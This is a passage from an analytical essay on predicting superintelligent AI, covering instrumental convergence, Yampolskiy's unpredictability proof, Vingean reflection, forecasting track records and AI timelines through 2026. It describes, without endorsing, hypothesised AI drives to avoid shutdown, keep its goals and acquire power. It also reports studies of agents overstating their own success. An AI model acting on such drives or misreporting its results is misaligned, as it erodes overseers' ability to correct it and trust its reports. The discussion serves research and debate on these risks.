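Prediction through design works if programmers can give an agent a goal that it will pursue stably, because a forecaster can then study the programmers to predict what the agent will do. Bostrom's track hypothesis of 1998 relied on this method. It clearly worked for Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote the criterion by which it chose moves. The method is less reliable for a system that acquires its aims through training, since the system may end up with aims its developers did not intend.

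Prediction through inheritance applies to minds made from a human template, such as Hanson's ems. A copy of a particular person would presumably start with that person's motives, but it might lose them as people or machines enhanced its abilities.

The third route works even if we don't know the agent's final goal. An agent with almost any goal has reasons to stay in existence, keep its goal, improve its abilities and acquire resources, because each of these helps it succeed. Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. We could infer from its superconducting cables that something had designed it to carry electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. A smarter agent is more likely to notice such instrumental reasons, so this route should work better as intelligence increases, the opposite of what the Event Horizon claim implies. IEET concludes more cautiously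 that this convergence on the same subgoals makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable".

Philosophers have recently challenged this third route in several ways. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. An agent is irrational about means only if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. An agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so abandoning it isn't a failure of this kind. Someone who stops wanting to be a doctor, for example, makes no mistake by leaving medical school. The objection seems strongest when the agent changes its goal all at once. It is less convincing when the agent can foresee that someone will change its goal next week, because it still has the goal today and could act now to prevent the change.

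Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a problem that matters more for forecasting. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have "limited predictive utility" because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, a billion dollars might give an agent more power than a seat in a government if it wants to build telescopes, but less if it wants to change the tax code. Tarsney adds that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the third route would work best for the most powerful superintelligence and worst for the many weaker systems that might come before it.

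The strength of an agent's drive for power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, partly because it may care a little about people elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish a version of convergence strong enough to show that AI poses a large existential risk. A weaker version could still support modest predictions, for example that an agent will usually avoid being switched off halfway through a task.

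Researchers can now look for such tendencies in existing systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses six kinds of task based on the classic drives. A second AI model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculate the share that score above 0.5. The tasks test what a language model writes, which may differ from what a more capable agent would do. The paper argues that the philosophical criticisms leave the safety concern in place but "change the empirical burden", so people who predict convergence need evidence for it.

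### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
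2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step works only if the person can predict all the decisions. A person can predict that a superintelligent driver will stop at a red light without being as smart as the driver. The proof therefore shows that some decisions must be unpredictable, but not how many or which ones. Yampolskiy accepts that "better-than-random statistical analysis" remains possible, and he devotes much of the paper to what people may still be able to predict.

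The proof doesn't depend on the size of the gap in intelligence. It applies equally to a machine slightly better than the best human and to one as far above us as we are above a goldfish. It also applies between two people: replacing "superintelligence" with "Kasparov" and "a person" with "a weaker player" gives a proof, in the same four steps, that weaker players can't predict all of Kasparov's moves. People have always lived with this limit. Patients can't predict every cut their surgeon will make, but they can often get a good estimate of their chances of recovery.

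Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes a forecaster's beliefs. In the chess example, a spectator who gave the engine a 99% chance of winning and then sees it win has a surprise of about 0.014 bits, where one bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. Learning all 40 moves brings a surprise of at least 40 bits. How predictable the engine is therefore depends on whether the spectator is forecasting the result or the moves.

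He also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the forecaster. This may be roughly right for actions, but it is wrong for the result of a chess game. If the engine's chance of winning rises from 90% to 99%, the surprise of seeing it win falls from 0.15 bits to 0.014.

Yampolskiy also gives an example from physics, where some processes are so complicated that the only way to find their exact future state is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that people can still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these processes with simpler rules that ignore the small details. This supports the hope of predicting outcomes without predicting actions, but only where such rules exist and someone has found them.

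The proof of unpredictability doesn't by itself support Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible. The programmers of a chess engine can guarantee that it never plays an illegal move by making it check every move against the rules, even though they can't predict which legal moves it will play. Safety is hard to guarantee outside chess because there is no complete list of forbidden actions. Yampolskiy comes closer to this point when he writes that countless paths lead to any goal and that most of them are unsafe, usually because of side effects.

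### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that designs its own replacement faces the same problem as its human builders. It can't check what the replacement would do in every situation, because if it could, the replacement would be no smarter than it is. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 report (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a similar human example, in which someone plans a driving route through a new city without planning individual steps and trusts their future self to manage the rest.

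The standard theory of rational choice helps little because it assumes that an agent already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Researchers therefore turned to agents that rely on formal proof. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The agent takes a different action suggested by the component only if the component also provides a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the default.

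If the component suggests rewriting the agent in a way that keeps this design, the agent has to show that its new version will behave well before approving the rewrite. It can't list the new version's actions, so it has to argue in general terms that the new version will act only on what it can prove, and that whatever the new version can prove is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, causes trouble for the second half of this argument. By the theorem, if a formal theory can prove "if this statement is provable in this theory, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A theory that could prove its own proofs are always right could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. So an agent with a consistent theory can't fully trust a successor that uses the same theory, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

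Giving the agent more trust leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

One partial solution is a ladder of theories, each of which justifies trust only in the one below. An agent that starts seven rungs up can justify rewriting itself only seven times. Another method allows endless rewrites but works only for certain kinds of claim, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by any given time. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an account of a later workshop, some designs avoid both the obstacle and the paradox but still behave oddly. In most of them, an agent that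 proves a hard theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later knows that it once proved the theorem but can't conclude that the theorem is true.

All of these problems arise even when the successor is an exact copy of the original agent. They are problems about certainty and self-reference, so they give little support to the idea that superior intelligence makes an agent unpredictable. Real agents are also unlikely to rely entirely on formal proof, as Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead.

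The research still matters for prediction because it concerns whether people who know an AI's goal would still know it after the AI rewrites itself. If each version could show that the next would keep its goal, people who knew the first version's goal could predict outcomes many versions later without understanding the designs in between. If each version could only be fairly sure, the prediction would become less reliable with every rewrite.

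### Checking what nobody has followed

People can sometimes be certain of a result that they haven't followed step by step. For example, mathematicians had asked whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A SAT solver, which is a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, produced a proof of about 200 terabytes that no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825, and a separate program checked the proof.

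No person could read it through. At 1,000 characters a second for eight hours a day, that would take about 19,000 years.

People can still trust the result, because checking a proof takes much less intelligence than finding one. The check is only whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, however clever the proof's author is. People have to trust the checking program and make sure the conditions given to the solver express the colouring problem, but those conditions are short compared with the proof.

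The proof was also not necessarily beyond human understanding. A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein that confirmed both versions. People can study the shorter one. Reading it at the same speed would take less than three days, though understanding it would take far longer.

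Someone who knew the solver's goal and competence could have predicted that it would settle the colouring problem, but could not have deduced from this whether the answer would be yes or no. Popper's argument still applies to the content of the discovery.

Few important questions have a checker this good. Engineers can test software against a precise specification, if they have one. Doctors can test an AI-designed drug without understanding how it works, but a trial may take years. If people can carry out a plan only once, such as a major change to the climate, they would have to judge it before seeing the result, and they might be in the position of the 11th-century householders looking at the sketch.

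Asking an AI whether its plan will work is an unreliable way to predict the outcome. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. The agents were worse at telling successes from failures after reviewing the finished work than before they started. Their estimates were best calibrated when they were told to look for bugs, but the researchers could detect the overconfidence only because they had a separate way to check which tasks had succeeded.

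For some questions, people may be unable to tell whether the agent succeeded even after they see the result. Suppose a superintelligent adviser designs a constitution intended to make a country just, and twenty years later most citizens say it has worked. They may be right, or the adviser may have been good at persuading them, and they have no equivalent of a proof checker they could use to find out.

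## How far ahead forecasts have worked, and whether AI has shortened the view

Nobody has equations for a whole society, so nobody can calculate its prediction horizon as Lorenz did for the atmosphere. But people can try to measure it by comparing old forecasts with what happened and finding how far ahead the forecasts stopped being useful.

### Skill against a baseline

A low Brier score, meaning a small average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, may only show that the questions were easy. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score of a simple baseline on the same questions:

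skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Forecasts no better than the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse ones have negative skill.

Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions about events one, five and twenty years away, and the baseline is to say 50% every time.

| Years ahead | Panel's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
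| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The panel in this invented example has a prediction horizon somewhere between five and twenty years. Narrowing that range would take questions about the years in between.

The same forecasts can have a horizon of twenty years when compared with coin-flipping and no horizon when compared with the base rate (the share of such events that usually happen). If only one in ten of the events happens, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. Against that baseline, the panel's score of 0.10 at one year is a skill of −0.11, and the panel has no useful foresight at any distance.

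### Why the record is thin

Few people have made long-range forecasts with probabilities attached and had them checked. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes all earlier evidence of long-range forecasting skill in politics as anecdotal.

Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* adds that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check, because the information is secret or nobody reliably measures the quantity any more. Population is one of the exceptions. A 1980 forecast on Open Philanthropy's list put the world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. Extending the growth rate of 1960 to 1974 would have given 6.9 billion, the same figure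 as the 1960 doomsday formula, so the forecast beat a sensible baseline by a wide margin.

Success at forecasting population may not be impressive, because population changes slowly and someone chose to ask about it. A researcher can make foresight look good by asking about things that change slowly, or bad by asking who will be president in 25 years. Random sampling would normally correct this bias, but Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to define the set of all important questions about the future.

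The Brier score also takes no account of questions that nobody asked. In 1988 Tetlock gave forecasters a list of countries that might declare themselves nuclear powers. When he repeated the exercise in 1997, the list also included Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Both had been part of the Soviet Union in 1988 and had since become independent with Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. This was one of the largest changes in nuclear politics in those years, but failing to foresee it did not worsen the 1988 forecasters' scores.

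This matters for the singularity because Vinge, as Sullivan put it in 1998, was worried about possibilities that people before the event could not imagine, and nobody can put such a possibility on a list of forecasting questions.

### A 25-year test in world politics

Tetlock's test is still the best evidence on how forecasting skill changes over decades. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each of 21 countries or groups, they estimated the chance that it would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

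Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". They compared the forecasts with a baseline that gave every country the base rate for the period. They calculated that rate afterwards from what had happened, which gave the baseline an unfair advantage. The last column below shows the specialists' skill against this baseline, calculated from published scores given to only two decimal places.

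| Subject and years ahead | Base rate's score | Other forecasters | Specialists | Specialists' skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| Nuclear, 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear, 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

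The nuclear specialists still had considerable skill after 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the changes that happened within that time and 9% to those that didn't. Their lack of skill at five years means little, because almost no changes had happened by then. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and both groups had lost most of their skill by the 25th year.

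Two questions about world politics, put to many of the same people in the same year, had different forecasting horizons. Horizons were shorter still for changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy. In Tetlock's larger study, experts had trouble beating base rates on these topics when forecasting one to five years ahead.

Only three countries on the nuclear lists changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' success depends on a small sample. They spent about a minute on each country, and their scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to rate many small risks as zero. More time and a finer scale might have improved their scores.

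Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves past 25 years and estimated that the border forecasts would become as bad as saying 50% every time just after 50 years. The forecasts must stop beating the base rate by then, because always saying 50% scores 0.25 and a base-rate forecast never scores worse than that. Based on the figures in the table, they may stop beating it not long after 25 years.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists said 5% and others said 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come by 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73 (higher is worse). We can't use a record from quiet decades to decide whom to trust about a rare event that would overturn everything, such as a singularity, because a single such event would reverse the ranking.

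### Futurists, science fiction writers and the date of AI

Other researchers have checked the predictions of people who wrote about technology. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about science but were not famous merely for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and the firm Arb Research spent about eight weeks finding and scoring their predictions.

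Holden Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" on these writers' predictions is hard to convert into a measure of forecasting skill. On his blog, Cold Takes, he judged them by how well you might naively expect a reasonably thoughtful person to do at some random thing they tried. That is a fair test of whether they were fools, but it doesn't provide a baseline for measuring skill, and few of their predictions included probabilities that anyone could score.

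Readers disagreed about the marking too. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The markers counted this as wrong, though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. The prediction is wrong if "space travel" means travel by ordinary people.

A much harsher review, also from 2022, took its sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The reviewer found 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions accurate, 7% of Kurzweil's and 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's. Several other futurists' predictions were too vague to score. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, tended to declare trends important just before they ended. The reviewer thought that most of these people applied one or two big ideas to every subject and seldom reviewed their mistakes. People with inside knowledge of a single industry did far better.

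The same review gives Caplan, Hanson's critic, a score of 100%, mainly for betting against other people's rash predictions. That takes some skill, but counting correct predictions is a flawed measure because anyone can score high by predicting that very little will change. The futurists scored low partly because they tried to say something surprising.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. If people say "in about twenty years" in every decade, the date contains hardly any information. That was a good reason in 2012 to distrust all such dates, but it was not evidence that human-level AI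 would never come.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge, who was more careful than most, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023.

As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left. AI systems do better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but none surpasses people in all areas, which was his standard in 2007. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, though few people would have disagreed. His thirty-year date is harder to judge. People arguably had the means by 2023, since the systems of 2026 grew out of methods that existed then, but nobody will know whether those methods are enough until someone succeeds.

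If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, Vinge's forecast will have come true up to 37 years after he made it, in a field where most predicted dates have failed. It would still be only one forecast, with a window 25 years wide. It also concerns when the singularity will arrive, which Vinge always treated as separate from predicting what happens afterward.

Kurzweil made so many dated predictions that his record should be easy to judge, but scores of his accuracy differ widely. Admirers put it at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. A reviewer who went through the list that one article cited for the 86% put it at 7%. The scorers differ in how readily they count inexact predictions as correct, since they could hardly disagree that much about what happened.

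The rounding is easy to see in Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, and it did not accelerate. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, about eighteen years later than he first forecast.

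His dates for AI have held up much better. Since 1999 he has expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he has put the singularity in 2045. Both dates are still ahead, but 2029 no longer looks early. Several professional AI forecasters now expect systems that outperform human AI researchers before then. He may turn out to be nearly right about the question he cared about most, despite his poor record on dozens of smaller ones. That would be some evidence for his method of extending trends in computing, but it wouldn't support extending every other trend in the same way.

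### Forecasts of AI since 2022

The deep learning boom has given forecasters much faster feedback, because many questions about AI come due within a year or two.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Measured by squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, about ten and five years too late for an event that was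 only three years away.

The institute started a standing panel of AI experts in 2025. Most of the panel's questions are about 2027, 2030 and 2040, so few of its forecasts can be checked yet.

The next well-known forecast made the opposite mistake. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which described month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research, ending in superintelligence. They included many numbers so that people could check the forecast. Their most likely year was 2027, and their median dates were somewhat later.

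In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software, the best score was 72% at the time of writing. The scenario predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best system got 74.5%. That forecast was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by only 2.5. It therefore had negative skill just a few months ahead, even though the scenario did rather well overall.

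Their later forecasts moved the other way.

| Month in 2026 | What the group reported |
| --- | --- |
| February | Measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July | The pace looks more like 75% |
| August | Expected dates slightly earlier again |
| November | The speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario |

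*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change in the forecast mainly to coding agents, which had improved faster than expected over the previous few months. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), also admits "huge weaknesses" in the forecasters' earlier method, which extended the trend in the length of task that AI can handle. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

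The November change was the largest. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called this "very unexpected". All of the forecasters now thought that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

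METR's estimate is rough, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five months could easily be wrong. Either way, people who follow AI full time and had published their reasoning in detail went in nine months from thinking their forecasts had been too fast to thinking they might have been too slow.

Other data make the scenario look much too fast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. If task lengths doubled every four months, a factor of 111 would put the scenario about 27 months ahead of OpenAI's figure. Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than this doubling rate between June and October, so the gap was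 widening.

These two results are compatible because one concerns how much AI speeds up research and the other concerns how long a task it can finish alone. A forecast can be too low on one and far too high on the other.

AI's biggest gain on a single test in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve by exploring. When the test came out in March, the best AI systems scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

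A fast rise like that is a forecasting failure only if people forecast something else. A graph of scores doesn't include anyone's forecast, so it can't show on its own that AI has become unpredictable. The two November figures show how hard it is to write a good forecasting question. Anyone who had bet in March that AI would not reach 90% by the end of the year would have won on one setup and lost on the other, with the same model in the same month.

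### A bend in a long trend

Forecasters of AI depend heavily on trends, so a sudden change in a long-running trend tests their forecasts more directly. OpenAI published such a trend in November 2026. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. This is the logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues used alongside the Brier score, so the loss curve is a record of the model's own forecasting skill.

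In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gave to the right next piece of code therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

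Someone who extended the old line in February, after three years of steady data, would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November. The new line fell by about 0.12 in those nine months.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bend appeared because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, so two years of delayed research arrived at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If that is right, well-informed people could have predicted the bend, and the curve should flatten again once the company has caught up. Ord suspects instead that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a rather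 small amount of text.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of general capability, the ECI and the MCI, stayed on trend while the loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. If so, a model that is better at predicting text would not necessarily be better at other work by the same amount.

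Capabilities have also improved while the loss stayed almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In those years models learned to work through long problems step by step and to act as agents, but a forecaster relying on the loss curve would have predicted no progress, even with perfect knowledge of it.

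### Wrong dates and wrong kinds

Most of the errors described so far are errors of timing. The 2022 forecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad five or ten years later than one did. Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly predicted that coding agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, but expected them to improve sooner than they did. Errors like these can have serious consequences, but someone who had prepared for the predicted event would still have prepared for the right thing.

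Forecasters make an error of kind when they leave the right development off their list of possibilities. Vinge's favourite route to the singularity in 1998, large numbers of small networked devices, looks like such an error so far, as does Hanson's expectation that people would copy brains before they could write equally capable software. Overlooking reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning may be another, since forecasters who judged progress by the size of training runs were watching the wrong stage of training.

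In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both can be right, because a company may know in advance that its next model will be stronger overall without knowing whether it will be able to design a virus or win a mathematics medal.

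This is close to the position of a chess spectator who knows who will win but not how. The uncertainty is less comfortable with AI, because people care much more about which abilities it gains first than a spectator does about which moves win the game.

Some trends have held up well. METR estimates the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR calls this length a "time horizon", but it has nothing to do with foresight. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in several ways, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The lengths were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every model's length by the same factor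 does not affect the doubling time.

Even a reliable slope needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising an AI time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treated the two steps as equal would expect the second too soon.

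Small disagreements about the slope of a trend also grow as forecasts reach further ahead, though not explosively. In early 2026 Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. Over one year, the first estimate gives a 4.5-fold increase and the second an 8-fold increase. Over three years, they give increases of about 90-fold and 500-fold. The disagreement is milder when expressed as dates, since a 64-fold increase takes 33 months on the first estimate and 24 on the second.

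The general indexes have mostly followed straight lines with occasional bends. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another pseudonymous LessWrong post, reports that the leading score on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, with a steady rate before and after. The speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. If each company speeds up once when it adopts the same new way of training, someone who understood OpenAI's speed-up could have predicted Anthropic's. Epoch AI, which produces the index, found a similar speed-up on three of four measures. The fourth, based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line.

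### What data would show a shrinking view

This evidence doesn't settle whether AI progress has become harder to foresee. Forecasts made in 2022 were too slow, those from early 2025 were too fast, and by late 2026 some of the same people thought their forecasts had become too slow again. The forecasters, questions and time horizons also differed. The record shows that people forecast AI badly, but they also forecast it badly in the 1960s.

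To detect a change, researchers would have to ask similar forecasters the same kinds of questions every year, at fixed distances ahead. This table of invented skill scores shows roughly what a shrinking horizon would look like.

| Year of the forecasts | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 2025 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2030 | 0.30 | 0 | below 0 |

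The horizon in the table is more than five years in 2020, about five in 2025 and about three in 2030. If people could foresee only a fixed amount of change, and the pace of change doubled every decade as Kurzweil estimates, a horizon of five years in 2025 would shrink to about 3.7 years by 2030. Researchers could test that model with real figures of this kind.

Keeping the questions comparable would be difficult, because tests that AI has mastered are replaced by harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If researchers can't say exactly what a model can do today, nobody can properly score last year's forecast of it. Questions about revenue, electricity use or employment would stay comparable for longer. A few questions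 about things that AI is unlikely to affect soon, such as the number of seventy-year-olds in 2031, would show whether the forecasters themselves had got worse.

Measuring a forecaster's skill against a prediction of no change can also mislead, because faster change makes that prediction easier to beat. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points in one year and a forecaster is off by 5. Her error is half that of someone who predicted no change. A few years later, the score rises by 40 points in a year and she is off by 16. Her error is now only 40% of the other person's, so she has more skill by this measure, although her error has more than tripled. Someone deciding how large a power station to build cares about the error in points, so researchers should publish the raw errors along with the skill, and use a continuation of the past trend as a second baseline.

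Brier scores can't detect developments that nobody thought to forecast, but a different exercise might. Each year, a group of forecasters would list every development they could think of for the next five years, however unlikely. Five years later, people who had not seen the list would choose the twenty most important things that had happened in AI, and someone would count how many were on it. If the count fell over successive lists, say from fifteen to ten to four, the future would be getting stranger in Vinge's sense, even if the Brier scores stayed the same.

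Five-year forecasts made in December 2026 can't be scored until December 2031. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will take over AI research in 2027, that will be about four years after the takeover. Three-month forecasts, repeated every quarter, would give a first comparison by the end of 2027.

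## What can be bounded, and whether an unforeseen future can be steered

It may be possible to identify things a superintelligence can't do without predicting what it will do. Nielsen used physics in this way in 1998 to rule out some futures. Several physical limits are exact enough to compare with today's hardware, and they hold whatever goals a superintelligence might have.

### Limits from physics

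Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres a second. Signals in optical fibre already reach about two-thirds of that speed, so no future mind could send messages around the Earth much faster than we do. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to get halfway round the planet, which would seem like 18.5 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A mind that fast would have to be compact, or consist of parts that seldom have to wait for signals from one another.

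Computing also uses energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so each operation takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erases about 3,000 bits, the chip uses nearly 60,000 times the minimum.

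Closing that gap would take sixteen doublings of efficiency, or 32 years at one doubling every two years. To go further, engineers would have to run chips at very low temperatures or build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

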